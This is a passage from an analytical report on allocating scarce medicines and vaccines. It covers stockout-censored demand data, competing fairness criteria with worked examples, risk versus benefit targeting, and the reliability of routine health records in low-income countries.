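Medicine forecasts often rest on a similar proxy. *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (2025) reports that many forecasters use a moving average of past consumption, even though local clinics and shops keep running out of contraceptives. The average is a reasonable guide as long as everyone who asks for a product gets it. When a clinic runs out, its records omit the patients whom staff turned away. A simple formula describes this loss of information, called demand censoring:

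recorded use = min(need, stock)

If a clinic has 120 units and dispenses 100, 100 people came for one, but if it has 50 and dispenses them all, the record shows only that at least 50 came.

Spending on American patients reflected barriers that the care-management model did not create. With medicines, the authority's own earlier deliveries limit the use that it later reads as demand. Suppose clinics A and B each need 100 units of a medicine every quarter, and the ministry has 140. In the first quarter it sends 90 to A and 50 to B, perhaps because A is nearer the warehouse. Both clinics dispense everything, so recorded use is 90 and 50. The ministry divides the next 140 units in proportion to recorded use:

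A receives 140 × 90/140 = 90

B receives 140 × 50/140 = 50

The split is the same every quarter. The arithmetic is correct, and each new quarter of data appears to confirm the forecast. An accident of the first delivery has permanently left A serving 90% of its patients and B serving 50%.

Extra supply corrects the split only slowly, if at all. If the ministry's stock rises to 160 units, the proportional rule gives about 103 to clinic A and 57 to clinic B. Clinic A then has slightly more than it needs, so its recorded use stops at 100 while B's can still grow. Even so, the split moves only slowly towards 100 and 60 in later quarters. With 200 units, enough for everyone, clinic B would still be short by about 29, 17, 9 and 5 units in the next four quarters.

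The loop can also shrink the total supply. If the ministry buys only what the clinics used last quarter, it will order 140 units even though patients need 200. If a late shipment then cuts one delivery to 120, recorded use falls to 120 and so does the next order. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) calls such cases spiral-down effects, and its analysis shows why forecasters should correct for stockouts.

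### Why the total hides the difference

A ministry might hope to avoid the problem by minimising unmet demand instead of copying past use. The usual version adds up the shortfalls at all facilities. Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, adopted this objective for Sierra Leone's national system. But in the two-clinic example the total is the same for very different splits:

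| Units to A and B | Shortfall at A | Shortfall at B | Total unmet demand | Clinics that turn patients away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 50 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 2 |
| 70 and 70 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 2 |
| 100 and 40 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 1 |

As long as both clinics are short, moving one unit from A to B adds one to A's shortfall and takes one from B's. A rule based only on the total shortfall therefore scores every split the same, from 100 units for A and 40 for B to 40 for A and 100 for B. The split it returns may depend on the software or on small forecast errors. Minimizing the number of clinics that run out would be worse, because a 100–40 split would score better than a more even one.

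The total is still useful because it penalises sending a clinic more than it needs. To distinguish between the splits, a rule has to count a large shortfall more heavily than several small ones. One way is to square the shortfalls before adding them, which gives 2,600 for the split of 90 and 50 and 1,800 for the split of 70 and 70. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* uses a more general formula with an adjustable parameter, α. At α = 0, the formula adds up everyone's benefit regardless of how it is distributed. Higher values give more weight to those who receive less.

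Neither correction works if the ministry treats recorded use as need. The two clinics' records show demand of 90 and 50, so delivering 90 and 50 meets it exactly. Unmet demand then appears to be zero at both clinics, and even a rule designed for equality would not change the split. The ministry needs a better estimate of need as well as a rule that accounts for distribution.

### Correcting the record of use

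Many forecasters drop the months in which a clinic ran out. Chung and colleagues did this, and they acknowledge that the remaining months may differ systematically from the dropped ones. The difference can be large for seasonal diseases. For example, a clinic might receive 100 courses of an antimalarial each month and be unable to carry any over. If its patients need 60 courses in each of eight dry months and 150 in each of four rainy months, they need an average of 90 a month, but recorded use averages 73. Dropping the rainy months, when the clinic ran out, lowers the recorded average to 60 and makes the forecast worse. At clinics A and B, which run out every quarter, dropping those periods would leave no data.

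A better correction uses the date stock ran out. If 100 courses lasted 20 days of a rainy month, patients were using 5 a day, or 150 in a 30-day month, the correct figure in this example. The calculation assumes that patients come at a steady rate and that someone recorded the date. *Factors influencing Drug Consumption and Prediction Methods* (2021) describes the standard method for estimating medicine needs, which adjusts six to twelve months of consumption for shortages. The method requires that typical facilities have not lacked essential medicines for more than three months of the year, a condition that fails where shortages are worst.

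Statistical models can use data from months with stockouts by correcting for the demand missing from sales records. *Censored Data Forecasting* presents one such model, which reduced both lost sales and stock levels in a simulated stock policy, although the paper calls for further tests on real data from different industries.

Such models have to make assumptions about the demand they cannot observe. In *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018) studied what happens without such assumptions. Their main example was police patrols, but the mathematics also fits a clinic that records either need or stock, whichever is smaller. They proved that any method guaranteed to find a fair allocation, whatever the pattern of need, must at some point send a very large quantity to each group in turn. For the two clinics, that could mean sending 120 units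 to B and 20 to A for a quarter. The ministry would learn that B needs 100, but A would turn away 80 patients while B had 20 units left over.

The same researchers solved this problem for cases where need follows a known type of distribution, such as the Poisson distribution, which often describes counts of independent events. The allocator can make its best estimate from the censored records, divide the supply fairly according to that estimate, and repeat. They proved that this process converges on the best fair allocation, and it did so quickly on Philadelphia crime data, which fitted the Poisson distribution well. Demand for medicines may fit less well, because an outbreak or a flood sends many patients to a clinic at once.

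### Estimates that do not depend on past supply

Another remedy is to estimate need from a source that stockouts cannot affect, such as the number of people in a clinic's catchment area. Chung and colleagues describe population-based estimates as less biased than consumption records but noisier, partly because they miss seasonal changes. In the two-clinic example, the noise does less harm than the bias. If a census overstated B's population by 20%, a proportional split would be about 64 and 76, or 6 units from equal. A split based on recorded use is 20 units from equal, and that error persists over time.

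Counting confirmed cases of illness may reveal need that pharmacy records miss, since a clinic without antimalarials can still test for malaria. This works only if the clinic still has tests and patients still come. Staff could also count the people they turn away, but they would miss those who stayed at home because they had heard that the clinic had run out of medicine.

Models that rank patients need outside information too. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) used recorded diagnoses to predict diabetes and adjusted for how much harder it is to get a diagnosis without health insurance. The model was well calibrated, but the researchers had to set the size of the adjustment from prior knowledge.

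### Use as evidence that a clinic works

Recorded use also reflects where people seek care, which population figures do not. On a field visit in Sierra Leone, Chung and colleagues found a small health post closed for two consecutive days, and residents said they often sought essential care at larger, more reliable facilities. A ministry that supplied the post according to its catchment population would send medicine to a place patients may find closed, and would understock the larger facility that already treats them.

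The objection is serious. Suppose clinic B is open so rarely that it can dispense only 50 units a quarter, however many it receives. An equal split of 70 and 70 would then leave 20 units unused at B and raise total unmet demand from 60 to 80. A split of 90 and 50 would be better, at least until B has more staff. Yet B's past records would look the same as before, with 50 units delivered and 50 dispensed.

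A small trial can help separate the two explanations. The ministry could send B 60 units instead of 50 for one quarter. If B dispenses all 60, some of its need had been hidden. If 10 remain while the clinic keeps short hours, staffing is probably the limit. This trial costs far less than oversupplying each clinic in turn. However, one quarter may be too short, because patients who are used to empty shelves won't all return at once.

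Leftover stock deserves more weight than low use, because the records of a clinic that regularly has medicine to spare show how much it can dispense, while those of a clinic that regularly runs out show only a minimum. Even with stock left over, low use is a reason to send the medicine somewhere else that the same patients can reach, because they may still need it.

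## Fairness criteria when there is not enough for everyone

Even an authority that has chosen a sensible target and corrected for stockouts will know more about some groups than about others. How much this hurts groups with poor records depends partly on capacity, meaning the share of people the supply can cover or the number of doses available.

Suppose two groups of equal size have the same range of true need, but one has thinner records. With little to go on, a model gives most members of that group a score near the average. Say the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same mean, and the standard deviation is 1 in the well-recorded group and 0.7 in the other. If the authority serves the highest scores first, the doses divide as follows:

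| Share of the population served | Share of doses going to the well-recorded group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 5% | 78% |
| 1% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

With complete records, each group would get half the doses at every level of supply. The gap grows as supply shrinks because the less well-recorded group's scores are less spread out, so the number of its members above the cut-off falls faster as the cut-off rises. When supply covers 1% of the population, about 18.5 in every 1,000 members of the well-recorded group score above the cut-off, compared with 1.4 in every 1,000 of the other. In Bachmat and Livni Navon's simulation of a 1% supply, the better-recorded group received more than 80% of the doses. The same records could therefore do little harm in a mass vaccination campaign but a great deal of harm in the allocation of a rare drug.

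### Six definitions

Computer scientists and economists have proposed many definitions of fair allocation between groups. In the formulas below, *f* is the chance that the allocation rule gives a person a dose, *y* is 1 if that person needs it and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the model's predicted risk for that person. E[… | A] means the average over group A.

**Demographic parity:** E[*f* | A] = E[*f* | B]

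Each group receives doses at the same rate, whatever its need.

**Equal opportunity:** E[*f* | *y* = 1, A] = E[*f* | *y* = 1, B]

People in need have the same chance of a dose in each group, so the true positive rates are equal.

**Calibration within groups:** P(*y* = 1 | *p* = *r*, A) = P(*y* = 1 | *p* = *r*, B) = *r*, for every score *r*

One fairness criterion requires predicted risk to match actual risk within each group. It applies to the predictions, whereas the other five apply to who gets the doses.

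**Max-min fairness:** choose the rule that makes the smaller of E[*fy* | A] and E[*fy* | B] as large as possible

The authority does the best it can for the group in which it reaches the fewest people in need per member.

**Proportional fairness:** choose the rule that maximises *w*(A) log E[*fy* | A] + *w*(B) log E[*fy* | B], where *w* is a group's share of the population

For groups of equal size, the authority will move doses from A to B if the number of people reached rises by a larger percentage in B than it falls in A.

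**Achievable equal opportunity:** E[*fy* | A] / *M*(A) = E[*fy* | B] / *M*(B), where *M* is the highest value of E[*fy*] that a group could have if it received the entire supply

Each group gets the same fraction of what the authority could have achieved by serving that group alone.

Max-min and proportional fairness come from the theory of dividing resources between individuals or organisations. Bachmat and Livni Navon adapted both by treating each group as a single claimant whose benefit is the number of people in need reached, relative to the group's size. They proposed the achievable version of equal opportunity themselves, because the original was designed for settings without a fixed limit on supply. They reasoned that people who could not be reached, however the available doses and records were used, should not affect the comparison.

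Equal opportunity and max-min fairness give the same allocation when need is equally common in both groups, the supply covers less than half the population, extra doses would help either group, and the authority can use a different cut-off for each group. They give different allocations when need is more common in one group. Suppose two districts of 1,000 people each have perfect records, with 100 people in need in the first and 50 in the second. With 60 doses, equal opportunity gives 40 to the first district and 20 to the second, so that each has a true positive rate of 40%, while max-min fairness gives 30 to each.

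### The criteria applied to 280 doses

In the earlier example of undiagnosed illness, groups A and B each have 1,000 members, of whom 200 are at high risk. The records identify 180 of them in A and 100 in B. Among everyone else, 20 of 820 people in A are at high risk and 100 of 900 in B, or one in nine. If the authority has 280 doses, exactly enough for everyone with a recorded diagnosis, the criteria give these results:

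| Criterion | Doses to A and B | People in need reached in A and B | Total reached | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first | 180 and 100 | 180 and 100 | 280 | 1.00 |
| Proportional fairness | 180 and 100 | 180 and 100 | 280 | 1.00 |
| Achievable equal opportunity | 156 and 124 | 156 and 103 | 259 | 1.08 |
| Demographic parity | 140 and 140 | 140 and 104 | 244 | 1.15 |
| Equal opportunity and max-min fairness | 108 and 172 | 108 and 108 | 216 | 1.30 |

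The price of fairness is the largest number of people in need that the supply could reach without a fairness criterion, divided by the largest number it can reach while meeting that criterion.

The equal opportunity figures follow from one equation. If A receives *x* doses, all of them go to people with a diagnosis and reach *x* people in need. B receives 280 − *x*, of which the first 100 go to people with a diagnosis and the rest reach one person in need for every nine doses. Equal numbers in need mean that equal rates require

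*x* = 100 + (280 − *x* − 100)/9

which gives *x* = 108. For the achievable version, the whole supply would reach 182.4 people in need in A or 120 in B. A split of 156 and 124 doses reaches about 86% of each maximum.

Proportional fairness leaves the allocation unchanged here. Moving one dose from A to B would cut the number of people reached in A by 1/180, or 0.56%, and raise the number reached in B by only a ninth of a person, or 0.11%. True positive rates of 90% in A and 50% in B therefore satisfy the criterion.

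Equal opportunity removes that gap but reaches 64 fewer people in need than ranking by risk. It moves 72 doses from A to B, so 72 fewer people in need get a dose in A and 8 more get one in B. A person in A with a known dangerous condition can lose a dose to someone in B whose chance of having that condition is one in nine. Someone who cares most about treating groups equally may accept this, but it is hard to justify to the patient in A.

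Testing would be far more efficient. If the authority tested 360 people in B without a diagnosis, it would expect to find 40 at high risk. It could then give 140 doses to each group, reaching 140 people in need in each and still 280 in total. The figure of 1.30 is therefore partly a result of leaving the records as they are.

The price also changes with supply:

| Doses available | Most people in need reached | Reached under equal opportunity | Price |
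|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |
| 280 | 280 | 216 | 1.30 |
| 380 | 291 | 236 | 1.23 |
| 600 | 316 | 280 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 360 | 360 | 1.00 |

With 200 doses, the authority can equalize the true positive rates without any loss by giving 100 to people with a diagnosis in each group. The loss from equalizing them is largest at 280 doses, where the known cases run out. By 1,000 doses, ranking by risk alone reaches enough undiagnosed people in group B to make the rates equal. An authority should therefore calculate the loss for the supply it expects.

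### How high the price can go

When need is rare, equal opportunity can greatly reduce the share of doses that reach people in need. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 10 of them in need, and there are 10 doses in total. The records identify all 10 people in need in A but give no information about B, where everyone has a predicted risk of 1%. Ranking by risk reaches 10 people in need. Equal opportunity has to give about 9.9 of the 10 doses to B, on average, and reaches only about 0.2 people in need across both groups. Ranking therefore reaches about 50 times as many, and the ratio would be about 500 if each group had only one person in need and there were only one dose. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that this ratio has no upper limit.

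They also proved that the effect generally runs in this direction when the better-recorded group has tail dominance. This means that, for every score the supply can reach, the share of members above that score is at least as large in the better-recorded group as in the poorly recorded one. Max-min fairness then gives the poorly recorded group at least as many doses per member as the better-recorded group, provided that predictions are calibrated within each group and extra doses would help both. The same holds for equal opportunity when need is equally common in the two groups. Under these conditions, both criteria give the poorly recorded group at least as many doses as demographic parity does, as the split of 108 and 172 illustrates.

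For two groups of equal size and calibrated scores, proportional fairness always reaches at least half as many people in need as the best unconstrained rule. Achievable equal opportunity reaches at least 1/*m* as many, where *m* is the number of groups. In the case with 10 doses, both criteria give 5 doses to each group and reach 5.05 people, just over half the maximum. The second guarantee is weak for a ministry that compares 20 districts, because it ensures only a twentieth of the maximum.

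The losses from fairness were smaller in the researchers' simulations. In one, supply covered 1% of the population, and ranking by risk gave every place to the group with better records. Max-min fairness gave that group slightly more than a quarter of the places and found about 30% fewer people in need overall than ranking by risk. Proportional fairness gave it about half and found about 20% fewer. In a second simulation, with supply for 15% of people and differently shaped scores, max-min fairness found about 8% fewer people in need and proportional fairness about 4% fewer.

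All these estimates of the loss from fairness compare a fair rule with the best use of well-calibrated scores, but many authorities start from something worse. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) examines selectors who rank candidates on noisy estimates and ignore the fact that one group's estimates are noisier. Random error then pushes some unsuitable candidates from that group to the top. In the paper's two-stage experiments, demographic parity improved the overall value of the selection by up to 40% and never reduced it by more than 2%, with smaller differences when there were more places. A fixed formula that ignores the error in an unreliable measurement could have the same fault, and parity might then improve both equality and the overall benefit.

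Coots and colleagues object more broadly that equalising rates can harm members of every group. Their example is lung cancer screening, where there are enough scans for everyone who should have one. Below a risk of about 2%, the expected harms of a scan, such as complications from unnecessary biopsies, outweigh the expected benefit. In data from an American screening trial, 74% of Black, 62% of white, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian participants were above that level. Screening 62% of each group would lower the cut-off to about 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic people and raise it to about 2.6% for Black people. Some people would then have scans likely to do them more harm than good, and others would miss scans they needed.

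The objection is weaker for a scarce vaccine that benefits nearly everyone. The extra doses in group B do not harm the people who receive them, but some people in group A go without. Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers may want some parity in cases like donor kidney allocation, even if this places a healthier Black patient ahead of a sicker white one. They ask policymakers to make that choice openly rather than by distorting the estimate of kidney function.

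### Why some criteria cannot hold together

Two proofs show that a model usually can't satisfy every attractive fairness criterion at once. Both arose from a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be rated high-risk. The score's developer replied that a high rating was equally accurate for both groups.

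Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that both findings follow from simple arithmetic. In terms of vaccines, let *n* be the share of a group in need, *v* the share of its doses that go to people in need, TPR the true positive rate, and FPR the share of people not in need who get a dose anyway. Then

FPR = *n*/(1 − *n*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × TPR

If the share of selected people who are in need (*v*) is the same in two groups but the share of each group in need (*n*) differs, the groups can't have both equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates, except in special cases such as perfect targeting. In the COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the equivalent of *n* is the reoffending rate, which was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance in these measures was unavoidable.

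A fixed supply adds another constraint. The number of people in need reached equals the number of doses multiplied by *v*, so

TPR = (doses per person in the group) × *v*/*n*

If *v* and TPR are to be the same everywhere, each group must receive doses in proportion to its need. For example, suppose two districts each have 1,000 people, with 200 in need in the first and 100 in the second. If half the doses sent to each district reach someone in need, an authority with 360 doses can achieve a TPR of 60% in both by sending 240 to the first and 120 to the second. Demographic parity then fails, and the FPRs differ, at 15% in the first district and 6.7% in the second.

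Unequal false positive rates matter less here than in court. A defendant wrongly rated high-risk may go to prison, while a person who gets a vaccine without strictly needing it loses little. Chouldechova likewise separates cases where a high score leads to a penalty from those where it leads to help. For scarce medicines, it is usually reasonable to give up equal false positive rates and focus on the people the allocation misses.

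Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score in each group among people in need, and the same average among people not in need. All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or need is equally common in both groups. They can hold approximately only if one of these is approximately true.

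Equal need does not by itself balance the scores, however. Groups A and B have equal need and calibrated scores, yet the average score among people in need is about 90% in A and 56% in B. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when need is equal, giving everyone the same score is a solution. In the example, that score would be 20%, and a lottery for the 280 doses would reach only 28 people in need in each group. Ignoring 80 of A's diagnoses, chosen at random, would be less wasteful and would make the records equally poor in both groups. It would reach about 209 people in need in total, still fewer than the 216 under equal opportunity. Balancing the scores in this way discards good information about A and adds none about B.

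Neither proof rules out equal opportunity for the doses. The split of 108 and 172 uses calibrated scores and changes only the cut-offs. Uneven records caused the gap between A and B, since need is the same in both. Unlike a difference in need, uneven records are something a health service can improve.

### Ranking by risk or by expected benefit

All the calculations so far treat need as a yes-or-no fact and assume that a dose helps everyone in need equally. The case of Ana and Boris shows what this leaves out. Ana was more likely to die, but the vaccine would save more people like Boris. If *Y*₀ is a person's outcome without treatment and *Y*₁ the outcome with it, an authority can rank people by

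risk: E[*Y*₀ | records]

or by

expected benefit: E[*Y*₁ − *Y*₀ | records]

with the sign reversed when the outcome is harmful. For a vaccine, the benefit is roughly the risk multiplied by the protection. Ana's is 10% × 30%, or 3 percentage points, and Boris's is 5% × 90%, or 4.5.

Risk is much easier to estimate than benefit, because records from before a programme show what happens without it. Nobody can observe the same person with and without treatment, so estimating benefit requires a comparison between people, ideally from a randomised trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an American system that used predicted time on unemployment benefits to choose who received employment services. The model improved on other states' models, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

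Sharma and Wilder (2024) tested the two approaches in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, using data from five randomised trials. The trials covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most trials, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained.

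The researchers imitated accurate estimates by letting the model see part of the outcomes in advance. Ranking by benefit then did substantially better than ranking by risk. Next, they biased the estimates by removing treated people with the largest apparent benefits and untreated people with the smallest. Ranking by benefit often still did better, even when the bias was fairly severe or when they gave extra weight to people at high risk. But most of the trials had too little information for accurate estimates. The results are therefore a reason to collect better data, but they do not guarantee that a benefit model built today will outperform a risk model.

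Vaccines may be an easier case than job training. If protection differs mainly by age, an authority needs only a few figures from trials to estimate people's benefit from their risk. Benefit is harder to estimate for a new drug tested on a small and uniform group of patients, so the authority might reasonably rank people by risk and exclude only those for whom the drug is known to work poorly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adds that ranking by risk can match common ideas about who deserves help.

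Uneven records also distort a ranking by benefit when they lead to an underestimate of risk in the poorly recorded group, which lowers that group's estimated benefit. Equal opportunity becomes harder to check because "people in need" now means people whom the dose would help, and nobody can identify them even afterwards.

### Training the prediction and the allocation together

Most authorities train a model to be accurate and then feed its predictions into an allocation rule. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* explains how making only one of these steps fair can still lead to an unfair allocation. If a model underestimates the benefits of treatment in a disadvantaged group, a rule that equalises predicted benefits may send that group more of the supply than the true benefits justify. A fairer model won't help much either if the rule maximises total benefit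 and most high-benefit patients are outside the disadvantaged group.

The paper's alternative is to train the model on three quantities at once: its average error, the difference in error between groups, and its decision regret. Regret measures how much fairness the allocation loses because the predictions are imperfect. If *W* scores the fairness of an allocation using the true benefits, then

regret = *W*(allocation based on true benefits) − *W*(allocation based on predictions)

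During training, the software calculates the allocation that each set of predictions would produce and how that allocation would change if the predictions changed slightly. It then adjusts the model to reduce a weighted sum of the three quantities.

The fairness score uses the paper's adjustable parameter α, which links several of the earlier criteria. When the score is applied to individuals, α = 1 corresponds to proportional fairness, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of everyone's benefit, and very large values approach max-min fairness. In the paper's single-budget problem, α = 1 gives every patient the same amount, whatever the model predicts. Very large values give the most units to the patients who gain least from each unit.

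In the experiments on patient records with α = 2, joint training reduced regret most when the model was simple. For a linear model, regret fell by about a third, from 0.193 under ordinary accuracy training to 0.130 under the best method. For the largest neural network, it fell only from 0.139 to 0.129. At α = 0.5 and 1.5, the advantage for that network disappeared, and some of the new methods did worse than ordinary training.

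Training on regret alone more than tripled the largest network's gap in error between the two racial groups, from 21.2 to 71.0 on the paper's scale. Adding the group gap to the training reduced the gap to 27.2 without raising regret, but adding ordinary accuracy worked just as well (27.3). In a separate test with artificial data, where the researchers could make one group's data noisier, adding the group gap reduced the disparity more than adding accuracy alone.

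On the present evidence, a health authority with a good prediction model would gain little from this method. The experiments also allowed each patient to receive any amount of the resource, which suits nursing hours or a clinic's stock better than single vaccine doses. The "true" benefits were constructed from patients' recorded chronic conditions and avoidable costs. If the records omit more illness in one group, joint training will fit the allocation more closely to those incomplete records.

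### Criteria computed from biased records

That weakness affects every criterion that depends on who was in need. In the example with 280 doses, ranking by risk serves everyone with a recorded diagnosis. An auditor who uses those diagnoses as the list of people in need will find a true positive rate of 100% in both groups and conclude that the allocation satisfies equal opportunity. The actual rates are 90% and 50%. If *r* is the share of a group's people in need whom the records identify,

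true rate = *r* × (rate among recorded cases) + (1 − *r*) × (rate among unrecorded cases)

For B, this is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 0%. The audit sees only the first rate and has no information about *r*.

The audit can even make a fair allocation look unfair. If the authority has 200 doses and gives 100 to diagnosed people in each group, it reaches half of everyone in need in both. Measured against recorded diagnoses, the rates are 56% in A and 100% in B, so the auditor would tell the authority to move doses from B to A. That would produce roughly the same split as a lottery among diagnosed people, with 129 doses for A and 71 for B, reaching 64% of those in need in A and 36% in B.

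Max-min fairness, proportional fairness and the achievable version use the same list of people in need, so they have the same fault. Calibration also has this fault. For example, the American care-management score was well calibrated for spending but not for illness. Demographic parity avoids the problem because it uses no health outcomes. But it requires an accurate count of each group's population, and equal treatment rates will leave more people untreated in the group with greater need.

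## Applying fairness criteria where records are thin

Any fairness criterion requires an authority to choose groups and know who belongs to each. Most also require it to know who was in need. In many low-income countries, routine health records are of little use for any of this.

### Choosing the groups

*Globalizing Fairness Attributes in Machine Learning* (Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues, 2023) traces the early formal versions of demographic parity and equal opportunity to American anti-discrimination law, which led researchers to focus on categories such as race and gender. Race is less useful in much of Africa. About 80% of Africans are black, most identify by nationality or ethnicity rather than race, and health surveys don't usually ask about race. A ministry that compared only racial groups might find no gap even if rural families received half as many doses as urban ones.

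For *The Case for Globalizing Fairness*, Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues, members of the same team, then drew up a list of attributes from earlier research and asked 57 experts in machine learning, health and policy how likely each was to make an AI health tool perform differently for different Africans. They also interviewed 28 of the experts. The experts rated literacy and education, national income, language, rural or urban residence, and race as the most likely, and sexual orientation and religion as the least. In November 2023, a survey firm questioned 672 members of the public in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. Most did not expect a tool to treat them differently, though 18% to 36%, depending on the attribute, thought it would perform better or worse for them.

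Race may have ranked so high because many health tools come from abroad. For *Nteasee*, Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues (2024) used the same public survey and interviews with 50 experts. They asked clinicians about an imported diagnostic model with three known limitations. Nine clinicians said its poorer performance for African Americans, whom most of them considered similar to their own patients, would influence them most. It therefore makes sense to check an American model's performance by race, but race is little help in deciding how to divide stock between two districts of Rwanda.

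These studies collected opinions about AI health tools in general and did not measure gaps in supply. The public survey was in English and open only to people who had finished secondary school and had heard of AI, so the people most likely to be missing from health records could not have taken part. Of those who responded, 58% had a bachelor's degree.

The list also leaves out some divisions that matter for supply, including displacement, identity papers and distance to a clinic. *Community engagement for vaccine delivery in low- and middle-income countries*, a review, cites Ethiopian data in which 46.6% of internally displaced children and 29.9% of refugee children had never received a vaccine. A single category for all displaced people would hide that difference. Identity papers matter when a programme finds people through official registers. In allAfrica's *Who Is Missing From Africa's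 AI Future?* (2026), the head of the health organisation Vital Strategies writes that nearly one in two under-fives in sub-Saharan Africa has no registered birth.

A ministry can't compare every possible group. *The Case for Globalizing Fairness* lists 12 attributes that describe individuals, and even with only two values each, they would produce 4,096 combinations. Rates for small groups are also unreliable. If 25 members of a group need a medicine and the allocation would reach 60% of such people on average, chance alone could easily put the measured rate anywhere between 40% and 80%. A ministry can reasonably start with a few divisions likely to affect whether a clinic ever records a person's need, such as travel time or language.

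Some attributes should stay out of patient files. Thirty-two African countries criminalised homosexuality when Asiedu and colleagues wrote in 2023, so recording a patient's sexual orientation there could endanger them. An anonymous survey is a safer way to look for disparities between groups.

### Estimating group membership from an address

Even when a group is well chosen, the records may not show who belongs to it. According to Asiedu and colleagues, ethnicity and religion are among the attributes that developers could obtain but usually have not collected. Analysts often estimate group membership from place of residence instead.

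Suppose a district has two zones with 1,000 children each. In the north, 80% of the children are displaced, and in the south, 20% are. Clinics have vaccinated 380 children in the north and 620 in the south, but did not record which were displaced. An analyst who treats all northern children as displaced and all southern children as settled will find a coverage gap of 24 percentage points.

At least two very different situations fit these records:

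| Cause of low coverage | Displaced children vaccinated | Settled children vaccinated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced families face the same barriers in both zones | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| The northern clinic is hard for everyone to reach | 43% | 57% | 14 points |

The analyst's figure of 24 points is wrong in both cases. The remedies also differ: displaced families in the first case may need interpreters or registration without papers, while everyone in the north needs a nearer clinic in the second. From the zone totals alone, coverage among displaced children could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. If the ministry sends a mobile team only to the north, the team will miss the 200 displaced children in the south.

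Asking a sample of families directly is much more informative than estimating from addresses, which is even less reliable when the census is outdated. With 100 displaced and 100 settled children chosen at random, the margin of error on the gap between the groups is about 13 points, which is usually small enough to tell these two situations apart.

### How accurate routine reports are

Routine reports leave out people who never come to a clinic, so a ministry can't use these reports to calculate a true positive rate. A health official in Somalia, interviewed for *Assessing Vaccination Delivery Strategies for Zero-Dose and Under-Immunized Children*, gave this omission as the reason routine vaccination reports can't show how many children are unvaccinated.

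Routine reports can also be wrong about the people who did come. Kananura, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Availability and the quality of key newborn data*, compared three months of registers and summary reports at 97 facilities in the Central African Republic, Ethiopia, Tanzania and Uganda. In Ethiopia, only 45% of facilities had complete register entries for newborn deaths and 32% for low birth weight. Across the four countries, reports matched a recount of the register as follows:

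| Item | Exact match | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Total births | 22% of facilities | 75% |
| Low birth weight | 24% | 39% |
| Newborn deaths | 19% | 21% |
| Newborn sepsis | 13% | 16% |

Percentage errors are larger for rare events partly because the counts are small, so missing one death out of three is an error of 33%. A forecast for a drug that treats a rare emergency would still have to rely on such counts. The researchers deliberately included some underperforming regions and left out facilities in conflict areas, so the figures are not national averages.

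Errors can also overstate need. *Concordance of rapid diagnostic test results* compared 2023 malaria tests in facility registers with the totals in DHIS2, the reporting software. The totals were accurate on average in Benin and Côte d'Ivoire. In the Nigerian facilities, the registers contained about 74 positive tests for every 100 in DHIS2. A ministry that allocated antimalarials in proportion to reported cases would send these facilities about a third more than their registers justified.

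*Routine data in a primary care performance dashboard, Ethiopia* found that 3,516 of the 15,578 facilities listed in DHIS2 in three regions (23%) had submitted none of the 26 items needed for its analysis over a year, and excluded them. An allocation model that also excluded these facilities would have no forecast for them, and one that treated their missing data as zeros would allocate them nothing.

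Reporting can be accurate in a low-income setting. In *Assessing the quality of data for selected reproductive health indicators*, a study of public facilities in Bangladesh, 92% of 13,612 reported values matched the original records.

### Measuring need outside the clinic

Household surveys can count people whom clinic records miss, because interviewers visit a random sample of homes. Suppose that after a vaccination campaign they find 100 children who had never been vaccinated before it began. The campaign reached 45 of them, so its true positive rate is about 45%. It reached 6 of the 30 from displaced families (20%) and 39 of the other 70 (56%). The margin of error on that 36-point gap is about 18 points, so the survey shows that the gap is real but gives only a rough idea of its size. Most large surveys save on travel by sampling clusters of neighbouring homes, which usually widens the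 margin.

Interviewers often depend on vaccination cards or a parent's memory. Serology, which tests blood for antibodies, needs neither, but it is expensive and its results can be ambiguous. Measles antibodies, for example, may come from the vaccine or from the disease.

Small sample visits are cheaper and can show which areas have a serious problem. In lot quality assurance sampling, a team checks a few people in each area and applies a fixed cut-off. If it checks 19 children per area and flags areas where 5 or more are unvaccinated, it will catch 93% of areas where 40% of children are unvaccinated and wrongly flag about 4% of areas where 10% are. *Building Data Triangulation Capacity for Routine Immunization* describes using this method to confirm problem areas that surveys and DHIS2 data had suggested. An authority that visits only those areas will miss places where the routine data look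 good but are wrong, so some visits should go to areas chosen at random.

### The Demographic and Health Surveys after 2025

For many countries, the main outside check on routine records was the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), an American-funded programme that ran more than 450 household surveys in over 90 countries from 1984. The US government ended its support in early 2025. In *Written evidence* to a British parliamentary committee, Abdel Ghany (2026) reports that the government cancelled a contract worth about $237 million. The cancellation affected some 60 planned surveys, including those already in progress in 25 countries.

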